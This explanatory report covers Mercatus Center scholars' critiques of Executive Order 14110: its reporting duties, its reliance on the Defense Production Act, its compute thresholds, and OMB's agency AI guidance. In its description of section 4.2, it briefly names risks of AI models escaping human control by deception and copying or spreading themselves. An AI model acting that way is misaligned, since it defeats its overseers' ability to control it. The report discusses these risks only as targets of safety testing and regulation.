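# Mercatus Center scholars' critiques of Biden's AI Executive Order 14110

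## What Executive Order 14110 required and who at Mercatus wrote about it

Executive Order 14110 was a presidential directive on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). President Joe Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. It was the broadest action any US president had yet taken on AI. Most of it set tasks for federal agencies, but one section required private companies to tell the government about their largest AI models.

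Several of the order's critics worked at or wrote for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University in Virginia. They objected to the order's breadth, its use of computing power as a measure of danger, its legal basis and its likely effect on innovation. They did not all agree about the legal basis, which an early article in Mercatus's magazine defended and a Mercatus brief of January 2025 called unlawful.

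### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, mostly to the president's own subordinates. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, an introduction for members of Congress, explains that no statute gives the president a general power to issue such orders, though lawyers accept that the power exists. An order has the force of law only if it rests on authority the president already holds, either under Article II of the Constitution or because Congress has delegated it. Biden could therefore use his own authority as head of the executive branch to tell the Commerce Department to write guidelines. He needed further authority to make a company hand over information, and for AI developers he relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950.

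Executive orders also cannot supply money, and section 13 of this one made all its tasks subject to the funds Congress had appropriated. The order's definition of "agency" excluded the independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, and at several points Biden could only encourage them to act.

Courts can strike down an order's measures, usually indirectly. The Supreme Court has held that the Administrative Procedure Act does not let courts review the president's own acts, but a company can sue the agency that carries them out, as Richards notes. The court may then have to decide how much power Congress delegated. A later president can also revoke the order. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in one line of a longer order, number 14148, according to the note to the US Code that Counsel Stack reproduces.

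### The order's parts and the reasons for it

*What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) goes through the order's thirteen sections one by one. The first three set out its purpose, principles and definitions. Section 4, the longest, covered safety and security. It gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards laboratory, 270 days to write guidelines for testing AI systems. It also started work on how to screen orders for synthetic DNA, how to label AI-made content, and the risks and benefits of models anyone can download.

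Section 5 called for faster visas for AI specialists, research programmes and measures to promote competition. Sections 6 to 9 called for reports and guidance on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, with separate instructions for health care, transport and schools. Section 10 gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the agencies, five months to write rules for the government's own use of AI. Each agency was to appoint a chief AI officer and, for risky uses, follow minimum practices such as impact assessments and continued monitoring. The remaining sections covered diplomacy, a White House council to coordinate the work, and standard legal provisions.

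Biden set out his reasons in sections 1 and 2 of the order, which AGORA reproduces in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). He presented AI as a technology of "both promise and peril". He warned that irresponsible use could worsen fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, push workers out of their jobs, stifle competition and endanger national security. He argued that AI was advancing so fast that the United States had to lead in governing it. The first of his eight principles was that developers and agencies should test AI systems before use, with biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure among the most pressing concerns. Others concerned innovation, workers, civil rights and the government's own competence. He also promised to address the risks "without unduly reducing" the benefits. Mercatus scholars later disputed whether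 the order kept that promise.

The range of these reasons matters for the legal dispute because concerns about biological weapons fit easily under a defense statute, while concerns about biased hiring software do not. The order addressed both, and its general statement of purpose covered every section.

### Section 4.2: who had to report, and what

AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, classifies the order as applying mostly to government. Section 4.2 was the main exception, and the critics discussed it more than any other part. According to the official text in the Federal Register (2023), the secretary of commerce had 90 days, until late January 2024, to impose two sets of duties. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was responsible for the work.

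The first set applied to companies that were developing a potential "dual-use foundation model" or had shown an intent to develop one. The term meant a model that was trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from unlabelled data), had at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and was useful across a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples: helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deception. A model that met these criteria was covered even if it had safeguards against misuse.

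Such companies had to report on a continuing basis about three matters:

- their current and planned training of these models, including the physical and digital security around the training process;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected them;
- how the models performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

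The order defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that helps determine a model's outputs in response to its inputs. Training adjusts these numbers, and the finished set of weights is in effect the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it, which is why the government wanted to know how well companies guarded them.

The tests were to follow NIST's guidance. Until NIST issued it, companies had to report the results of any testing they had done on these dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

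Section 4.2 did not require companies to obtain a licence or wait for approval before training or releasing a model. Whether it required testing is less clear. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, the Mercatus brief on the order's legality, describes its provisions as "testing and reporting requirements". The section's wording supports "reporting" better than "testing", since, at least in the interim, a company that had run no tests on the listed dangers had no results to report.

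The second set of duties concerned hardware. Any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster had to report this, along with the cluster's location and total computing power.

### The interim thresholds

The definition of a dual-use foundation model depended largely on what a model could do, which is hard to know before it is built. Biden therefore told the secretary of commerce to set and regularly update technical conditions for the reporting duties. Until the secretary did so, three numerical thresholds applied.

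The reporting requirements applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. They also applied to any computing cluster that was housed in a single data centre, had a network running at more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

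An operation here is one step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The order counted both integer operations, on whole numbers, and floating-point operations, on numbers that a computer stores as a set of digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. The two model thresholds are totals for the whole of training, while the cluster threshold is a theoretical maximum speed. A cluster running continuously at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, and could reach the biological threshold in under seventeen minutes. Real clusters run below their maximum and would take longer.

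A compute threshold is a rule that starts to apply at a set amount of computation. In *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the Institute for Law & AI calls the order's threshold the "first living example" of one. The European Union later wrote a threshold into its AI Act, and California's legislature put one into a bill that the governor vetoed. The Mercatus authors' criticism in 2024 was mainly about whether such a number tracks danger.

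Section 4.2 also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules for American cloud providers. They would have to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity, and make sure that their foreign resellers checked customers' identities. Biden based these rules on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and a national emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015, so an objection to his use of the DPA does not apply to them.

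### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950 to meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. Neenan and Nicastro (2023) describe it in *The Defense Production Act of 1950* as a broad set of powers to influence domestic industry in the interest of national defense. The original act had seven titles. Nicastro (2024) told a congressional committee that four of them lapsed in 1953. These covered requisitioning property, controlling wages and prices, settling labour disputes and restricting credit.

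The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) summarises the act's three remaining titles. Title I lets the president require companies to accept defense contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III lets the president expand productive capacity with loans, grants and purchase commitments. Title VII contains the general provisions, which among other things let the president collect information from companies, make voluntary agreements with them and stop some mergers and takeovers.

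Biden cited the Defense Production Act (DPA) in section 4.2 without naming a title. Since the section demanded information and neither placed orders nor paid for factories, it needed the power in Title VII. Mehra identifies the clause Biden plausibly relied on. It lets the president require reports and inspect records as "necessary or appropriate" to the administration of the act, and also gather information for industry assessments, which are studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

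Both uses depend on the meaning of "national defense", which Congress has widened several times. According to Mehra, it covered military and atomic energy programmes in 1950. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the protection of critical infrastructure. Biden drew on the wider definition when he said the reporting requirements were meant to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and critical infrastructure. The word "availability" fits a statute about supply, but the two Mercatus readings of the DPA differ on whether reports on safety tests have anything to do with supply.

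### Mercatus and the authors

Mercatus publishes research on regulation, markets and economic policy. Its faculty director is the economist Tyler Cowen. While the order was in force, George Mason University's *Benjamin Klutsey is the Mercatus Center's next executive director* (2024) announced a change in the centre's day-to-day leadership. Klutsey had earlier managed its programmes on financial regulation and monetary policy. On AI, Mercatus scholars have generally favoured narrow rules over broad ones. Two of their filings to federal agencies urge a "sectoral approach", in which each regulator handles AI within its own field.

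The centre takes no collective position in its papers, so each judgement on the order belongs to the scholar who wrote it. Mehra's brief carries a notice that its views are not official positions of Mercatus or the university. The scholars also published a good deal in outside magazines and their own newsletters, and Mercatus lists those pieces on its website beside its briefs.

Matthew Mittelsteadt was a research fellow and the technologist for Mercatus's AI and Progress programme, according to the Mercatus Center's page *Matt Mittelsteadt*. He has a master's degree in cybersecurity and writes *Digital Spirits*, a newsletter on AI policy. He was at Mercatus when Biden signed the order and left soon after Trump revoked it. *New Cybersecurity and AI Scholar Joins Cato* (2025), dated 20 February, announced his move to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

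Alden Abbott approached the order as a competition lawyer. He was general counsel of the FTC from 2018 until he joined Mercatus as a senior research fellow in January 2021, according to IPWatchdog's *Alden Abbott*. He oversees antitrust research at Mercatus.

Dean Ball arrived when the order was already five months old. A notice by the Alexander Hamilton Institute, or AHI, on whose board he sits, had him starting as a research fellow at the beginning of April 2024 and helping to develop the AI and Progress programme. He came from the Hoover Institution, where he had managed work on state and local government, and he kept up his own newsletter, *Hyperdimensional*. In spring 2025 he went to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as a senior adviser on AI, as Jamison (2025), in *Dean Ball Named Senior Policy Adviser at White House S&T Office*, reported. He took that post only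 after the revocation. In July 2026 he joined the AI company OpenAI to lead a new policy team, according to Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?*

Nabeel Qureshi, a technology entrepreneur and writer, held a visiting position at Mercatus. Ashley Mehra was less closely affiliated with the centre than the research fellows were. When her brief appeared in January 2025, she was a second-year student at Yale Law School and an Emergent Ventures Fellow, an award from a Mercatus programme for promising individuals. She had earlier run government affairs for a technology startup.

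Adam Thierer had left Mercatus for the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, by the time Biden signed the order. The Federalist Society lists him as a senior fellow at R Street. Readers often count him among the order's Mercatus critics because he was a senior fellow at Mercatus for twelve years.

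## Late 2023: first judgements on the order's breadth, reporting duties and paperwork

*A New Executive Order Establishes Some Guideposts for AI Strategy* (2023) was one of the first responses from Mercatus, and it was mostly friendly. It appeared in Discourse, the centre's magazine, on 3 November 2023, four days after Biden signed the order. The emailed edition names no author, and the authorship remains unconfirmed. Mittelsteadt may have written it, since he had written *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (2023) for the magazine that August and shared the article's enthusiasm for AI diffusion, the spread of AI into everyday use. However, the Mercatus Center's April 2024 list of his commentary does not include the article.

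The author took the order's breadth as a sign that Biden was serious. Many of his earlier executive actions had been "messaging orders", which announced principles and changed little, whereas this one made specific and far-reaching demands. It also redirected the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government computer systems. The fund had been helping agencies digitise their forms, as a recent law required, but would now prioritise AI, particularly generative AI.

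### The defence of the Defense Production Act

Much of the article responds to critics who had attacked Biden for using a Korean War statute. They had stressed the statute's Title I power to commandeer production, which Biden had not used. The author replied that Biden had "specifically" invoked the power to gather information through Title VII industry assessments, although section 4.2 of the order names no title.

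The author argued that presidents use the Defense Production Act routinely. Congress had renewed it in amended form in 2018, and the Defense Department listed 19 current projects under Title III, with authorisations from both Trump and Biden, for technologies ranging from hypersonic missiles to large batteries.

According to the article, the Obama administration set a precedent in 2012 for using the Defense Production Act to demand information from companies. It used industry assessments to make telecommunications companies report their use of foreign hardware, as part of an effort against cyberespionage. Congress had reauthorised the act twice since then, which the author took as approval of "this type of application". The author therefore considered Biden's use of the act "not absurd, unprecedented or an abuse of power".

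The 19 Title III projects show that the act is in regular use, but Title III is about financing production, so they are not evidence about compulsory reporting. The Hill's *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn’t intelligent*, an opinion piece attacking the order, describes the provision behind the reporting duties as "rarely used". That can be true even if the act as a whole is used often.

The 2012 case is closer because both times the government compelled companies to describe a technology out of concern for national security. But the telecommunications companies were reporting hardware they used, while section 4.2 also required AI developers to report models they were only planning to train and the results of their safety tests. The article mentions the survey in only one sentence and does not discuss whether that difference matters. A vote to renew a whole statute also does not show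 that Congress approved of a particular earlier use of it, unless members had that use in mind when they voted.

The precedent is a good answer to the claim that Biden's action was unheard of, but a weaker one to the charge that he had exceeded the statute. *A President's Council On Artificial Intelligence*, published in The New Atlantis on 20 November 2023, complained that the order "strains the law's intent". Mehra later argued that the act covers only information tied to the supply of goods and services for national defense.

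### What the reports were for

The author also worried that applying the power too widely could threaten privacy and have a chilling effect on the industry, but thought nobody could judge either danger until the details of implementation were known. The author accepted that some industry assessment of AI was needed but would have preferred a narrower one, focused less on research and development and more on AI diffusion.

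Section 4.2 had the opposite emphasis. It called for information from a few developers about training and model weights, but not about who was using AI or for what. By the author's own account of the power, the purpose of an assessment was to measure a national asset and compare it with China's. The section therefore left a gap, because a country can own the best models and still make little use of them.

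The author was more confident about where the data would go. BIS, which was to collect the reports, is a national security agency, not a consumer watchdog, and half of its mandate is to promote American leadership in strategic technology. The author expected the government to classify the data, and expected other agencies to wait for information-sharing agreements even if it were declassified. The author therefore considered consumer regulation based on the reports "unlikely in the near future". This prediction rested on how agencies usually behave, as the author named no legal rule that would stop BIS from passing the reports on. The author also conceded that the reports could inform new regulation aimed at weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and similar threats.

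### Abbott's test for regulation

Abbott's *The Biden Executive Order on AI* (2023) appeared on the blog Truth on the Market on the same day as the Discourse article. Abbott examined almost everything in the order except the reporting duties. He treated the order as a plan for regulating the economy and asked whether anyone had shown a need for it.

The usual economic case for regulation begins with market failure, meaning that a market produces a worse result than it could. Abbott replied with the idea of government failure, which he took from the economist James Buchanan. Officials also make mistakes and respond to poor incentives, so an attempt to correct a market can leave people worse off than the original problem did. Abbott therefore asked whether intervention would cost less than the problems it addressed. He said that the administration had not determined this, and that the supposed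 harm to markets from AI was "purely theoretical and hypothetical".

The test is reasonable but hard for anyone to pass so early. Abbott did not estimate the costs on either side. The harms of a new technology are always hypothetical at first, and waiting until they are real is itself harmful if they turn out to be large. Abbott also quoted with approval James Broughel of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, who called the order a case of "Ready! Fire! Aim!". In *Reactions to the Executive Order*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the phrase, saying the order contained plenty of aiming and no firing, since it mainly told agencies to study problems and propose answers. Some of those studies could have supplied the comparison Abbott wanted.

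### Competition, workers, equity and consumers

Abbott's most detailed objection was to section 5.3, on competition. It told agencies working on AI to address "concentrated control of key inputs", stop unlawful collusion and keep dominant firms from disadvantaging their rivals. Abbott read this as a hint that large firms should not buy the inputs that would make them more efficient. He argued that antitrust law protects competition, not individual competitors, and that the antitrust agencies already deal with collusion.

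The same section encouraged the FTC to use its existing powers, including rulemaking, to keep AI markets fair and to protect consumers and workers. Abbott, formerly the commission's general counsel, thought the FTC almost certainly had no authority to write competition rules, and he knew of no statute that specifically empowered it to protect workers. He also worried about the FTC's power to bring cases against "unfair methods of competition". He thought the commission's November 2022 policy statement read that phrase so broadly that it could attack nearly any conduct it found distasteful. He expected the courts to reject that reading, but thought the risk of a case might discourage firms from using AI inventively.

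The clause gave the FTC no new powers, so if Abbott was right that the agency could not write competition rules, the order did not change that. His point about deterrence still holds, because a firm may drop a useful product rather than spend years winning a lawsuit. He cited no firm that had done so, but four days after the signing it was almost certainly too early for an example.

Abbott also worried that guidance under Sections 6 to 8 might become regulation. Section 6 told the Labor Department to publish best practices for employers on matters such as job losses, pay and the collection of data about staff. He acknowledged that existing law limited these provisions. Section 7 dealt with civil rights, and he feared that agencies would use words like "equity" to penalise outcomes they considered unfair, which could skew hiring, government contracts and public benefits towards groups the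 administration favoured. He found Section 8, on consumers, extremely broad because it invited rules and guidance from agencies across the government.

The worry about section 7 is more justified for the clause on public benefits than for those on housing and credit. The housing and credit instructions were about "unlawful discrimination", which the law already forbade, while the call for "equitable and just outcomes" in public benefits was less precise and gave officials more discretion.

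Abbott wanted Biden to withdraw the order's regulatory parts, including the antitrust provisions, and keep those that dealt with core federal concerns. He did not object to the sections on immigration and research grants. He wrote that he was "not qualified to comment" on the provisions covering national defense, homeland security and the government's own use of AI, though he allowed that they might be well-grounded. He therefore made no judgement on Section 4 and did not argue against its reporting requirements.

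### Would the order have imposed "enormous new costs"?

Abbott warned that the provisions he opposed could impose "enormous new costs on the private sector", but this is hard to sustain as a description of what the order required. Mowshowitz, in *On the Executive Order*, went through the text section by section and concluded that it "mostly demands a lot of reports, almost entirely from within the government". The trade publication Digiday similarly noted that the order could not make companies follow any particular standard for watermarking AI content or change how they handled personal data.

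The provisions Abbott singled out affected companies indirectly, by telling agencies to publish best practices, issue guidance, consider rules or use existing powers. An agency would usually have had to make a rule under an existing statute before a company faced a new legal duty. The order's main direct demands on companies were in section 4, which Abbott had set aside. Even there the burden was probably small, at least at first. Mowshowitz judged that the reports would cost little compared with the computing power that triggered them, and challenged critics to name a part that would be hard to write.

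But Abbott was describing what would happen if agencies carried out the provisions, and others shared his fear. Thierer, by then at R Street, warned that agencies could gradually turn voluntary guidelines into "a sort of back-door regulatory regime". Nabeel Qureshi of Mercatus replied to Mowshowitz that regulations usually start out reasonable but are "a one-way ratchet", citing institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects. Mowshowitz conceded that such slippery-slope arguments are usually valid and that this was the correct reason to worry about the order, but he did not expect it to happen in this case.

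Companies that wanted federal business might also have faced costs without any general regulation. Some observers told Digiday that standards for technology sold to the government could spread to the wider market, and section 7 provided for guidance on hiring for federal contractors. The size of those costs is a guess. "Enormous" was a forecast about rules that nobody had yet written, and in January 2025 Mehra still had no dollar figure even for the reporting requirements.

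### Paperwork inside the government

The burden on federal agencies was clearer because OMB had published draft rules for their use of AI on 1 November. Before using a system that affected the public's rights or safety, an agency would have to assess its impact, arrange an independent evaluation and test it in real conditions. The agency would also have to consult affected groups, monitor the system in use, train its operators and offer a remedy to people it might have harmed.

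The Discourse author, who was most excited by the order's push to spread AI through government, predicted that this list would mean "a lot of paperwork". Red tape had already slowed the digitisation of federal services. But the administration was recruiting AI specialists and had discouraged agencies from banning generative AI outright, and the author took this as evidence that it understood the danger of red tape.

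Mittelsteadt (2023) urged OMB to adopt a "diffusion-centric AI strategy" in *How Do We Prepare the Government for AI?*, a comment he filed on 5 December, the deadline. He cited AI that already worked, such as GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that could produce a more accurate weather forecast in one minute than the National Weather Service's best models produced in hours. The Defense Department had also built a program called GAMECHANGER to search its own policies, which together were longer than a hundred copies of *War and Peace*. He wanted every agency to hold sessions showing staff what such tools could do, because he thought fear of AI would fade only with direct experience of it.

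Mittelsteadt's main argument was about opportunity cost. The draft contained eight new minimum practices for AI that affected rights or safety. He wrote that it was unclear whether they would be burdensome, but argued that OMB should count the services people would go without while an agency worked through them.

He gave the example of machine translation. Officials may trust human translators more, but there are too few of them to translate for everyone in real time. If an agency delays or blocks the software, some people will have no translation when they need one, and in that case delay "may indeed be the irresponsible option". He also said that an ordinary digital tool would sometimes be better than AI, but that an agency could not choose fairly if the AI option came with years of process and millions of dollars in costs.

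The example is persuasive where the alternative is no translation at all, but less so where a mistake does serious damage. Mittelsteadt himself suggested that chatbots could conduct consular interviews, where a mistranslated answer might lead to someone being refused a visa. An agency would learn which kind of case it had by testing the system in real conditions, one of the practices in the draft. The right amount of process therefore depends on the use, though this does not refute his request for a light touch. He evidently returned to the subject in a later policy brief, which the Mercatus Center lists as *Lost in (Machine) Translation*.

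OMB's draft told agencies to remove barriers to responsible AI, but its list of barriers left out what he considered perhaps the biggest, the bureaucratic process. Developers often had to follow rules written by officials they could not reach. He proposed "regulatory burden notification channels" through which the junior staff who write code and contracts could tell senior officials which rules were getting in the way.

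He also wanted agencies to measure "depth of adoption". The annual inventories required by the order would record which AI systems an agency had, but not whether anyone used them. He thought agencies should track how often and how deeply staff relied on each system, using standard measures from OMB and perhaps NIST. These figures would reveal both unused tools and departments that relied too much on automation, so they would also be useful to people more cautious than Mittelsteadt.

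### What OMB did with the advice

OMB issued its final memo, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024. In the accompanying response to comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), OMB counted 208 written submissions and grouped them by topic without naming who made which point, so readers can't trace a change in the memo to Mittelsteadt's comment from that document alone.

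OMB did make some changes in the direction he wanted. Commenters had warned that the definitions of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI could cover harmless uses, and OMB adjusted the wording and removed some uses from its lists, though it added others. It encouraged agencies to use existing procedures for notifying the public, and promised shared templates so that each agency would not have to create its own forms. But other commenters feared that chief AI officers would excuse too many systems from the minimum practices, so OMB required the officers to certify every waiver annually and publish a summary of the reasons.

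The memo did less to meet Mittelsteadt's specific proposals. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) set out 21 duties for chief AI officers. They included removing barriers to responsible use and promoting the benefits of AI within the agency, which is close to his call for education. None required the officers to run a channel for complaints about burdensome rules, and the memo's overview still described the barriers as matters of infrastructure, data, cybersecurity, workforce and generative AI.

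Officers had to track whether AI applications performed well and advanced the agency's mission. But the extra detail Young required in the inventories from 2024 covered risk, including the risk of inequitable outcomes, and not how much staff used the systems.

The minimum practices remained compulsory. According to the consultancy ML Strategies, agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt them for each system that affected rights or safety, obtain a one-year extension or a waiver, or stop using the system. Mittelsteadt also became more critical. By April 2024, The Federalist's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024) had quoted his view that "new restrictions" were potentially catastrophic for the spread of AI in the public sector.

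M-24-10 did not depend on the order alone. When a commenter questioned whether OMB could make agencies stop using AI that broke the rules, OMB cited two statutes, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act. Both required OMB to update its AI guidance to agencies periodically, so revoking the order did not by itself end that duty.

In April 2025 the Trump administration's OMB replaced the memo with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, finds parts of it similar to the Biden guidance, but more flexible, with more left to each agency. M-25-21 binds only agencies, though it may also affect contractors, according to Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy*. Mittelsteadt had asked for greater flexibility in 2023,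 but neither account connects the change with his comment.

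## 2024: the case against compute thresholds and for regulating conduct

The reporting requirements depended on a compute threshold, and in 2024 the debate shifted to whether that threshold made sense. Dean Ball argued in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that counting the operations used in training would not identify powerful models for long.

The essay dates from around the middle of April 2024, since Ball mentions that the music generator Udio came out that week. Going by the starting date AHI announced, he had probably been at Mercatus for a week or two. But he published the essay in his own newsletter and did not mention Mercatus, so the argument is his own and not Mercatus's.

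### Compute as a cost

Ball began with James C. Scott's argument in *Seeing Like a State* that governments impose simple measures on complicated things to make them "legible", or easy to administer. After the French Revolution, for instance, the state replaced local units with standard ones such as the kilogram. When generative AI surprised officials in 2022, they wanted a similarly simple measure, and counting training operations let them watch the most powerful models and leave the rest alone.

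He objected that compute, the arithmetic that goes into training, is a cost. He compared the threshold with the Dodd-Frank Act, which treats banks differently according to their capital. Companies generally want to grow, so few will shrink to escape a rule. AI developers, however, want to use less compute whether or not anyone regulates them, and a threshold gives them one more reason. Start-ups, universities and Chinese companies facing export controls have to economise because they have little compute. A small gain in efficiency can save OpenAI or Google millions of dollars. Techniques for saving compute then spread, so a capability that takes 10^26 operations today should soon take fewer.

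Some of Ball's evidence concerned model size rather than training compute. He cited a Cohere model that beat the original GPT-4 with about one-eighteenth as many parameters. But training compute also depends on the amount of data, so a small model trained on a lot of data may save much less compute than its size suggests. The largest developers have also used their efficiency gains to train bigger models. Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. A given capability does take less compute over time, as Ball said, but leading companies have not used less compute overall.

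Ball thought regulators had two choices, and he disliked both. They could keep raising the threshold to match the frontier, so that only the largest American companies had to comply. He doubted this would do much for safety, because those companies already tested their models extensively and smaller developers would soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. Or they could leave the threshold at about 10^26. As hardware became cheaper, the rule would bring much of the industry under government oversight, at great cost and despite little evidence of harm so far.

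He wanted the government to stop using compute as a trigger for regulating models, and instead to amend existing law where it did not fit AI and speed up work on voluntary standards for safety and testing. But he accepted that officials could still require reports at frontier scale, to give them "some peace of mind". Section 4.2 did something close to this in 2024, when its main threshold was above every known model. The essay therefore gives little support for abolishing the reports, though it does give a reason to worry about what else legislators might attach to the same threshold.

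### A worked example

The standard estimate of training compute is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training a family of language models, uses the formula to cross-check its own figures. It counts only active parameters, because its models use just part of the network for each token.

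Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the figure in the research group Epoch AI's list of large models. This is a little over a third of the order's threshold, and Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to cross it.

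Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is above the threshold. Epoch AI estimated from the hardware and training time that training it took 4.6 × 10^26 operations. By the formula, that would be enough to train a model of Llama's size on about 190 trillion tokens.

*Compounding Intelligence* (Qureshi 2024), a Mercatus study, cites an estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year. Matching Grok-3 would take about 1.6 × 10^26 operations one year after its release and 5.8 × 10^25 after two. The requirement would fall below the 10^26 reporting threshold after about 18 months, in the late summer of 2026. If compute needs halved only once a year, it would do so in the spring of 2027. In either case, a developer could then build a model as capable as Grok-3 without having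 to report it under the 10^26 rule.

Falling prices, by contrast, widen the rule's reach. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in rented computing, and that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. More companies can therefore afford to cross the threshold, even as crossing it becomes less significant.

### The threshold as a first filter

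Heim and Koessler wrote their paper at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford. They were answering another critic, Sara Hooker, but most of their defence also applies to Ball's essay. They conceded that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to mean greater capabilities, which tend to mean greater risk, but none of these correlations is perfect.

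Heim and Koessler argued that a regulator still needs a way to decide which models to examine first. Compute is easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training begins, while there is still time to secure the computers and the model weights. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing how the model works. Capability tests provide more information about risk, but they can't be run before the model exists, and a company can choose tests that suit it. They would therefore use the threshold to pick out models for scrutiny and the test results to decide what precautions to require. They thought the order mostly used its threshold this way.

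Heim and Koessler also argued that the threshold is hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. But methods improve, as Ball pointed out. Heim and Koessler called this natural progress, not evasion, but the distinction does not help a regulator much, since the model falls below the threshold either way. They proposed updating the threshold, which led to something like Ball's dilemma. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, so that it still corresponds to the same capability, and also a reason to raise it, so that it does not burden universities and small companies.

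*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a late 2024 article in Transformer, has a better answer to Ball's doubts about a rising threshold. New dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Testing those models gives the government some warning before smaller developers catch up, even if the rule never applies to them. This is a good reason to watch only the frontier, if the largest training runs produce the most capable models.

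The lower threshold for biological models, 10^23, had a weaker justification. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether it made sense, because there was little research on how the abilities of such models grow with compute. Specialised biological tools also need about a hundredth as much compute as general models, so many more developers could build them.

### Models above 10^26 by 2026

By mid-2025, Epoch AI's list had 33 models above the European threshold of 10^25. Only Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above the order's threshold of 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) names Grok-3 as the first to exceed it. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. The threshold still mattered before then because the order required companies to report models they were planning to train.

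The same study projected about ten notable models above 10^26 by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its 2027 projection ranged from 10 in the conservative scenario to 80 in the aggressive one. These models are hard to count exactly because companies increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

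Ten or even 30 models, several of them from the same companies, are not "much of the AI industry". Ball was too early if he expected a fixed threshold to reach that far by now, but he was right that it would cover more of the industry over time. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, which suggests how many models a threshold could cover once the frontier has moved well past it. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

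The count leaves out capable models that fall below the threshold, and the evidence on those models supports Ball. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Such models do better with more computing power at the time of use, which the threshold does not cover. OpenAI's smaller o3-mini soon matched o1 in mathematics and coding, even though Epoch AI thinks the mini models probably took less than 10^25 operations to train. Heim and Koessler had expected the link between training compute and risk to weaken only gradually.

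*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models in use, suggests that a model trained with 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^26 if it is given extra computing when it is used. The paper still recommends compute thresholds as a "useful pre-screen" for models in training, but denies that they can govern what happens after training.

### Regulating companies instead of models

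Ball later proposed a different trigger. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper written before Ball joined the White House science office, he and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the law should apply to large AI developers as companies. Their sample wording covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI.

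Part of their case was that training compute had become hard to define. It was unclear whether a developer should count failed training runs or the computing used to generate artificial training data, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. Legislators could answer these questions, but states might answer them differently, and companies would have reason to prefer definitions that kept them below the threshold.

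They also pointed to dangers that do not come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. A rule that applied to the whole company could cover both risks. It could also require disclosures at regular intervals, which would avoid arguments about when an updated model counts as a new one.

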